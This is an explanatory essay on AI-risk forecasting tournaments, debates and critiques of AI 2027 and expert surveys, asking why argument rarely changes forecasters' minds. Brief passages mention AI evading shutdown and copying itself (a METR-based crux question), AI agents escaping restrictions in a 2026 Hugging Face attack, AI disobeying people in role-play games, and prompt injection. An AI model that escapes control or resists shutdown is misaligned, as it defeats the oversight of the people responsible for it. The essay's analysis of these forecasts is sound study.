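The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. It wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future accurately tended to hold particular views of the distant future, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Participants were either experts on dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, or superforecasters. Williams, writing with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

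The participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. FRI rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to use teams and cash prizes to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill until the two groups converged on good predictions, but they didn't converge.

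The largest disagreement was about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The groups were often much closer about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035. AI companies reported gold-medal scores in 2025, earlier than either group expected, but that doesn't show which group was closer to the truth about extinction.

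Commentators suggested several reasons why participants had not persuaded each other. Scott Alexander thought that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that they had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, said that discussion within the teams had tailed off.

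In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), FRI says it designed its second study partly to test these criticisms. Of the three published criticisms, only Laird's could have influenced the design, because it appeared in March 2023, a month before the study began. Alexander and McCluskey published theirs in July, after the study had finished at the end of May. FRI may well have heard their objections privately before then or thought of them itself.

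### Eight weeks of argument

For the second study, an adversarial collaboration, FRI recruited people who disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested some of them.

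FRI asked participants to spend three to ten hours a week on the project and paid them by the hour. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls and an online forum, and stepped in when discussions became hostile.

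The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

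The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Each median moved by a fifth of its starting value. The sceptics' small movement is hard to interpret, because their median rose while their mean fell. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing mistake.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and many leading figures in AI had signed a public warning about the risk. One participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and another now thought it more likely that AI would take control without causing a catastrophe. The sixth gave no reason. So at most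 three of the six lowered their forecasts because of an argument. The study also had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news that spring without debating anyone.

### What kept them apart

FRI found little sign that the two sides had misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, it asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups' lists largely matched. For example, both groups wrote that the sceptics doubted extinction because it would take many separate steps and because killing every person is hard. But someone can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing, and a few participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

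The groups also agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

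When FRI asked about the next thousand years, the groups came close to agreeing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. This suggests that timing accounts for much of the dispute, but the new question also covered more outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. FRI changed the period and the outcomes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the agreement. A broader definition alone doesn't seem to be enough. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

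Rosenberg and colleagues think a more basic difference lies behind these numbers. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that humans had wiped out many large mammals after reaching new continents, and thought that something more intelligent than humans might do the same to us. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on participants' accounts of their own reasoning. The evidence that the two groups had different expectations about timing is stronger, because FRI asked for those expectations as numbers.

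### How to score a crux

FRI also asked the participants to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. From these estimates, FRI calculated how likely they should think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

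Here is an invented pair of forecasters. A thinks the event is 40% likely and B thinks it is 20% likely.

| | A's chance of catastrophe | B's chance of catastrophe | Gap in points | A's forecast divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 | 20 |
| If the event happens | 35% | 3% | 32 | about 12 |
| If it doesn't happen | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 | 20 |

The current forecasts follow from the other two rows. A's is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%, and B's is 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%.

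A good crux should be expected to reduce the gap. If q is the probability of the event, the expected gap is

q × 32 + (1 − q) × 9.5.

The difficulty is that A and B disagree about q:

| Probability used for the event | Expected gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A's, 40% | 18.5 points | 0.5 |
| A compromise, 29% | 16.0 points | 3.0 |
| B's, 20% | 14.0 points | 5.0 |

Nobody can consistently expect to change their own mind in a particular direction, because they should then have changed it already. A therefore expects to stay at 20% on average once the question is settled, and expects B to rise from 1% to 1.5%, which would hardly narrow the gap. B expects to stay at 1% on average, and expects A to fall to 15%, which would close about a quarter of the gap.

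As a compromise, FRI converts both probabilities into odds and takes their geometric mean. A's odds are 2 to 3 (0.67) and B's are 1 to 4 (0.25), so the mean is 0.41, or a probability of 29%. FRI's actual scores use logarithms instead of percentage points because it considers a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The choice of scale matters here because, if the event happens, A and B are further apart in percentage points but closer as a ratio.

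By the same arithmetic in points, this invented crux is better than the best one the participants found. That question asked whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. FRI illustrates it with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap in points |
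|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds them | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is 22%, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, apparently because they applied the 5.35% reduction in their logarithmic score to the gap in points. The difference is trivial, and with either figure the best available question would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

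Answering the question would also bring Blake and Yael closer only if METR found nothing and Yael became less worried. If METR found these abilities, the two would be further apart than before. Most sceptics said they would respond to a demonstration, and the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents could escape their restrictions, but it wouldn't settle the question unless an evaluator concluded that AI had all three abilities.

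#### Questions that matter to only one side

FRI has a separate score for how much a question would tell one person. The score is the expected gain in information as a share of what that person would gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. On this measure, the invented question would remove about 9% of A's uncertainty and 7% of B's. The most useful question on the list for each participant would remove a median of 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

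The questions that each group found most informative hardly overlapped. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment and war between major powers, while the sceptics cared more about new technologies that could kill everyone, and about AI seeking power or swinging an election. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If several leading alignment researchers became much less worried, concerned participants would too, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their view at all.

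FRI lists the question about alignment researchers as the one most likely to widen the disagreement, but this partly depends on how it combines probabilities. In its example, Riley put the risk at 30% and Claire put it at 0.0000001%. Riley gave a 20% chance that the researchers would become less worried, in which case Riley's forecast would halve to 15%. Otherwise it would rise to nearly 34%. Using Riley's 20%, the expected gap between the two forecasts stays at 30 points. Claire gave the event a 1% chance, and combining the two probabilities gives just under 5%, which raises the expected gap to about 33 points. The extra three points come entirely from Claire's doubt that the researchers will become less worried.

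Some popular topics were poor cruxes. The median person in each group said that US economic growth averaging 4% a year until 2030 would make no difference to their forecast. AI solving novel maths problems also would not have changed either group's forecasts much, which suggests that the impressive mathematical results of 2026 would have done little to resolve their disagreement.

FRI's method has limits besides the small number of participants. They considered one event at a time, so the scores can't show what would happen if several surprising events occurred together. There may also be better questions than the ones FRI tested. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the original report's referred to its "potential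 and pitfalls".

### The Munk Debate

Speakers in stage debates mostly try to persuade the audience. On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

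Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed that AI was an existential threat and 33% disagreed. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a discussion on LessWrong, records that 92% also said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organisers collected the closing votes by email. An early count put agreement at 61%. The final figure was closer to the opening vote, and Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, puts the shift at 4%. LeCun and Mitchell won because the side that gains votes wins under the debate's rules, though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

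A shift this small could easily come from the emailed votes alone, if people on one side were slightly more likely to send them. The 3% is also presumably a net figure, so many more people could have changed their minds. For example, if 10% of the audience had switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 7% had switched the other way, the totals would have moved by three points even though 17% had changed their minds.

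The motion was also too vague for the vote to measure much. One sceptic in FRI's study said that a 1% chance of disaster was a high risk. That person could have voted with Bengio and Tegmark while giving a much lower probability than either of them. Someone could also have lowered their estimate from 30% to 5% during the evening and voted the same way both times.

The vote did not measure whether the four debaters changed their minds, and they had come to defend positions they already held in public. According to one of the LessWrong commenters, LeCun predicted that large language models would soon be obsolete. More than three years later, companies still build their leading AI systems on these models. A prediction like that is a better test of a debater than the audience's vote, but only if the debater says beforehand what a wrong prediction would mean for the larger argument.

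The AI 2027 and normal-technology camps, whose best-known members include Kokotajlo and Kapoor, have also debated each other. *On different worldviews*, by a writer who leans towards the normal-technology side, says that the speakers didn't have enough time to discuss their cruxes properly. The two camps got further in their workshop and joint essay, without an audience to win over, but mostly by finding points they already agreed on rather than by changing their minds.

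### Saying in advance what would change your mind

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, came closer to a test because Cotra kept asking Narayanan what he would have to see to expect faster change.

Her most specific suggestion was a fairly general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that "worked out of the box" and would send emails and book flights well enough that Narayanan would want to use it. He said this would be a big shift. People had expected such assistants as soon as GPT-4 came out, he said, but had run into unreliability, high costs, missing context and prompt injection, in which hidden text overrides an AI's instructions. If all of these barriers were overcome within a year or two, "even for one application", he would want to understand how it had happened so fast, and it would "significantly change my evaluation".

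He agreed to think again, but didn't say what he would then believe. The test also depends partly on his own taste, because the assistant has to be one he would want to use. Since then, his public statements haven't treated the condition as met. The joint essay of November 2025, for instance, allowed that AI might still be unable to book flights reliably years later. Cotra's deadline is the end of 2026, and his own "one-to-two year period" would end in about April 2027, so the condition could still be met.

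Narayanan accepted other tests too. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He would also be impressed if a company developed any real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in the laboratory. That would contradict his claim that AI has to learn such skills through real-world use.

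Cotra also asked Narayanan to imagine that outsiders could see inside AI companies and found AI doing the work of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. METR's researchers studied Anthropic from the inside in 2026, but they looked at how much AI was speeding up research, not how far the company trusted AI to run its affairs. Their report meets at most part of Cotra's condition.

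Cotra doesn't seem to have moved towards Narayanan either. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, she argued that automated research might soon cause an intelligence explosion. Most of the questions in the earlier exchange were about what would change Narayanan's mind, so readers have fewer commitments from Cotra to check her later views against.

Narayanan also doubts that narrow yes-or-no questions are the best way to settle such disputes. He would rather have each side list many indicators, collect the data and then judge which worldview fitted better. This would avoid resting a large dispute on one flight booking, but people who disagree about AI would probably also disagree about the fit. Starting would also be hard. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* tried to reduce their conversation to separate claims and found this surprisingly difficult.

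#### What a bet can settle

A bet forces two people to agree on exact wording and gives the loser a reason to admit the result. Suppose again that A thinks an event is 40% likely and B thinks it is 20% likely. B agrees to pay A $70 if it happens, and A agrees to pay B $30 if it doesn't. A expects to gain 0.4 × $70 − 0.6 × $30 = $10, and B expects to gain 0.8 × $30 − 0.2 × $70 = $10, so both should accept.

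Settling the bet on the event may not resolve their disagreement about the catastrophe. If A wins, their forecasts of the catastrophe will be 32 points apart instead of 19. They would learn more if, when they made the bet, they also wrote down how each result would change those forecasts. They can't usefully bet on extinction in the ordinary way, because nobody would be alive to collect.

### Debate compared with new evidence

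New results have often changed forecasters' views more than any of these debates did. After METR's report on Anthropic, for example, Lifland moved his forecast earlier by more than two years. Even in FRI's adversarial collaboration, the most common reason the concerned participants changed their views was the public reaction to AI.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which FRI published in June 2026, reports the answers its standing panel gave that April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, under a definition that requires AI to beat excellent professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters had expected the maths gold medal, a much easier milestone, five years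 later than the experts did.

The two sets of answers can't establish that four years of new AI models changed minds when months of discussion couldn't, because FRI asked different people about different events. The panel gave dates for the arrival of AGI, whereas the tournament and the adversarial collaboration were mainly about whether AI would destroy humanity. The 2023 sceptics already expected very capable AI by 2100 and still thought a catastrophe very unlikely, so two groups can agree on when such AI will arrive but disagree about how dangerous it is.

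The comparison is unfair to debate in other ways. FRI chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly and could defend their views, which probably made them harder to persuade than most people. The participants had eight weeks, while the panel's members had years of news to respond to. A new result also gives everyone information they didn't have, whereas experienced debaters have usually heard each other's main arguments before. If they have already taken those arguments into account, they are right not to change their minds when they hear them again.

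A controlled test would randomly assign similar forecasters to debate an opponent, read a summary of recent results, do both, or do neither, and would ask everyone the same questions before and after. FRI could then subtract the change in the group that did neither, which would reflect the news alone, from the changes in the other groups.

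## Objections to publishing such forecasts at all

Some critics raise objections that would remain even if debate and new evidence improved the forecasts. They doubt that anyone should publish such weakly supported numbers for a general audience, or that experts have any valid basis for them. They also object to who pays for the work and to how the forecasters present it.

### Life decisions and toy models

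*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) is mostly technical, but it concludes by objecting to how people use such models. titotal objects to people attaching "shoddy toy models" to science fiction, promoting the result on podcasts and, most of all, "basing life decisions" on it, which he says he has seen happen. He doesn't mind the models or the fiction on their own. As a physicist, he expects a model to have a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to data before anyone acts on it. He declines to offer his own forecast, which he thinks would also be shaky, and advises people to make plans that would survive extreme uncertainty about AI.

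The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Lifland's example was law school, which is expensive at the start and brings its benefits over a whole career. Someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that AGI is far away, while avoiding all such commitments because the future is uncertain assumes that it could be close. Lifland therefore thinks people have to choose between intuition alone and intuition combined with a model, and he prefers the combination. He also found titotal's advice hard to apply, because "extreme uncertainty" could mean spreading the probability of AGI evenly over the next thousand years or giving some weight to AI companies' very early dates.

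A rough model could help Lifland's student decide whether to go to law school, but not if the decision is close. Suppose, using invented figures, that law school costs her $200,000 in fees and lost earnings, and later earns her an extra $500,000 unless AI makes lawyers redundant first. She should go if the chance of that is below 60%. The AI 2027 model originally gave a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and about 30% after corrections. If those figures applied to lawyers, she should go either way. But if the degree would earn her only an extra $350,000, the threshold would be 43%, so she should go under the corrected figure but not under the original one.

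The authors also compare their work to US military war games that simulate an invasion of Taiwan. These games leave the players better prepared, even though nobody expects the games to predict the war accurately. The comparison is a better defense of the scenario than of its date, because a war game can expose a weakness whatever year the war begins.

Players in the AI Futures Project's role-playing exercise learn from a variety of outcomes, whereas readers of AI 2027 get only two endings. According to the group's *About Us* page, the exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder, because that is the last point at which the story feels close to a robust prediction. Between 8 and 14 players then spend four hours acting out what follows. Most games end with superintelligence, but the AI sometimes obeys people and sometimes doesn't,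 and a few games escalate into a world war.

#### When a bad model is worse than none

Readers who sided with titotal replied that a flawed model can do more harm than intuition because people trust numbers more. One mentioned *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity in Europe before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. This example shows that a flawed model can mislead people, but it doesn't show that AI 2027 misled anyone.

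The danger is greater for readers than for the authors. Lifland adjusts his model's output for what the model leaves out, but a visitor who sees only a graph doesn't know how much to adjust. "Intuition plus a model" is therefore a better description of the authors' approach than of most readers'.

The authors also said they published to show where their dates came from and to let others improve the model, which titotal and Johnson then did. They argued that large errors are normal in a young field. Kokotajlo mentioned Tom Davidson's influential earlier model of AI takeoff, in which correcting some key inputs seems to move the median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. Such errors are a good reason to publish models for other forecasters to check, though if errors of ten years are normal, other people also have good reason not to plan around a particular date.

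One writer on AI governance praised titotal's technical work but disagreed with his advice. The writer argued that far more people ignore AI than overreact to it, and that in politics there may be no plan that works on every timeline. Someone who expects AGI within a few years should go into government now, while someone who expects it in 30 years should build up expertise first, and a compromise may do neither well. The writer also looked for life decisions that people had based on AI 2027, and thought that examples such as saving less or having children later were reasonable precautions that did no permanent damage. That conclusion is too reassuring, because some people who put off having children will no longer be able to have them.

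Zvi also thanked titotal for the critique but thought it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That objection is fair when forecasters use the model as one source of evidence among several, but less convincing when the model helps to persuade a million visitors.

### What expert guesses can support

Critics of AI Impacts' surveys object that AI researchers have no technical basis for predicting the distant future. Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were carefully analysing the risks, and the survey doesn't ask them to justify their answers. He would rather fund research on each risk and benefit. Van Erven called the questions about extinction "baseless speculation" and said that such vague ideas were distracting from more urgent problems.

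AI Impacts gives two replies. The first is that people have often assumed or claimed that nobody working in AI worries about human extinction. This would reassure the public if it were true, so it is worth knowing that it is false.

The survey refutes this claim even if its sample is badly biased, because more than a thousand researchers in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, whatever those who didn't reply think. The refutation would hold even if the median were 1% instead of 5%. It also wasn't much needed, because many leading figures in AI had signed a public warning months before the survey. The survey is more useful as evidence that such worries are common in the field, but that conclusion does depend on who replied.

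The second reply is that every policy on AI already relies on guesses about the future. A government that speeds up a technology or regulates it carefully is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. AI Impacts argues that when no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of the decision-maker.

This is a good reason to ask researchers, but it justifies using their figures only if the figures are accurate enough for the decision. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of whatever risk exists. If the risk is 5%, the rule prevents a catastrophe in 1 case in 200, and if the risk is 10%, in 1 in 100. A government would probably want the rule either way. If the risk is 1 in 20 million, as answers in the "1 in X" format might imply, the rule does almost nothing. The decision therefore depends much less on whether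 the median is 5% or 10% than on whether people who write "5%" mean anything like 5%. Averaging thousands of answers won't correct an error that the question causes in all of them.

Neither reply justifies quoting "5%" as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. AI Impacts largely agrees. It says people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates, and that urgent further analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. That is close to what Dietterich wants. However, AI Impacts also calls the 5% median its "headline result", which makes it easy to quote the number without that advice.

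Grace responded to the charge of distraction by telling Scientific American that different concerns about AI together make a stronger case for caution. She agreed that extinction shouldn't be the only subject of research but thought it deserved at least one survey.

### Funders and shared social circles

Critics also suspect that these groups produce the results their funders want. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human survival. Some researchers suggested that the movement had influenced how the survey asks about extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's AI campaigns, said that more people were having second thoughts about letting the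 movement set the agenda for the industry and its regulation.

Grace replied that she could hardly disprove the charge of being an effective altruist, but that she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. She added that her colleagues' opinions varied more than people thought. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that this kind of work has been easy to fund, so nobody needs to please a funder, and that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents. Paying 2,000 people $50 each costs $100,000, and it would be strange to spend that much on reducing bias while trying to bias the results.

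These are good answers to an accusation of deliberately slanting the results, but they don't rule out a subtler effect, since money may be easy to find because funders already care about the question. On the wording, AI Impacts says the survey asked half of the respondents about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before it first mentioned extinction. This weakens the argument that the survey primed everyone to think about extinction, but it doesn't answer the complaint about which subjects the survey covers.

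Open Philanthropy has also paid for criticism of its views. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that a contest for ideas that might change the foundation's views on AI drew 135 entries. The foundation gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.38%. Open Philanthropy said that it had not specifically funded the tournament, although it had paid for some of Tetlock's earlier planning and later became a major funder of the institute. A foundation that wanted only alarming forecasts would be unlikely to have rewarded that report. Funding probably influences which questions researchers ask more than the answers they get, and its influence on the questions is the more plausible part of Weiss-Blatt's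 complaint.

The AI Futures Project has faced similar suspicions, some of them expressed as satire. Diehl's *AI Slopocalypse 2027* parodied the scenario as a product of "echo-chamber feedback" and of an ideology that provides its authors' income. A parody isn't evidence, but the list of people who reviewed drafts of AI 2027 does show how closely connected the field is. It includes Cotra, Greenblatt and Zvi, but also the sceptic Gary Marcus. titotal pointed out that some of the "hundreds" of reviewers had seen only parts of the text. The AI Futures Project replied that Marcus, who said he had read a little of it, had been sent the whole website. Either way, the list doesn't show what the reviewers thought of the scenario.

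The same page discloses that the project's chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and charitable foundation. The page doesn't name the project's funders, though the group has disclosed its main ones elsewhere. Epoch AI's late disclosure that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath did more damage than any of these ties, because contributors had already done the work without knowing who was paying.

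### The year in the title

When AI 2027 came out, the year in its title was not its lead author's median forecast. Scott Alexander wrote in the launch post on Astral Codex Ten that the authors had kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had only about a one in five chance of moving at least that quickly. But the scenario's front page called it the authors' "best guess". Both descriptions can be true if "best guess" means the most likely year, but few readers would work that out from the title.

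titotal thought that AI 2027 had spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. Lifland partly agrees about the story. He told AXRP that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument, and that reaching a wide audience was one reason for writing one. Critics worry about exactly this, because vivid details can make an unlikely story more convincing.

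The authors deny that they overstated their case. They point out that they claimed on the front page only that trend extrapolations had "informed" the scenario, called predicting superhuman AI an "impossible task" on the website, and said in two notes later in the story that the uncertainty was growing. They concede that they could have explained better how much guesswork such forecasts involve. Lifland said that they wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them seem too confident. But AI becomes superhuman in 2027 in both endings, so the second ending doesn't show uncertainty about the date.

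The authors added a note about uncertainty, dated 22 November 2025, to the website more than seven months after publication. In it, they explain that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. The newspaper stories about a "delay" can't have prompted the note, because they came out after the new model of December 2025. titotal's critique is a more likely cause, since the authors mention the note in their reply to it, but they say only that they wanted to prevent misunderstandings. They did not change the title, the web address or the dates in the story.

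#### Rival scenarios

The authors had expected people to disagree with the story, and offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative. They also offered to bet on disputed forecasts, and to pay at least $250 to anyone who changed their minds enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario. The first alternative, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), appeared within days and used *AI 2027* as a starting point. In its round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project welcomed this as what the authors had hoped for.

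titotal wrote one too. In *Slopworld 2035*, AI that is *less* intelligent than people ruins humanity because hype, greed and overconfidence lead people to rely on it. The story begins with the decline of a small architecture firm and ends in nuclear war. titotal says that it probably won't happen and that it isn't a forecast. The AI Futures Project praised him for writing it but noted that he doesn't stand behind it as firmly as the group stands behind AI 2027. This is consistent with his criticism, because he had objected to presenting a story as a forecast and not to writing one.

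Other organisations have avoided a single story with dates. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published five scenarios that vary in how fast AI improves and how many developers control it. In one, "The Plateau", AI progress runs into a shortage of data. *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes two scenarios for 2035 from the Foresight Institute, which calls them "not predictions or endorsements".

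Publishing several scenarios together makes readers less likely to fix on one date. But without probabilities for each scenario, readers can't tell which to prepare for, and the writers can hardly be wrong. AI 2027 gave specific dates, so its writers could at least calculate how far events had fallen behind their story. The Foresight Institute partly addressed the lack of probabilities by working with Metaculus on forecasting questions about milestones in its scenarios, which lets other people estimate how likely those milestones are.

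The AI Futures Project has kept writing scenarios. In April 2026 it said it was mostly working on its "next big scenario", and by August it had published AI 2040. That title also contains a year, but AI 2040 is a recommendation, so taking 2040 as the group's new forecast for AGI would be a bigger mistake than taking 2027 as its earlier one.
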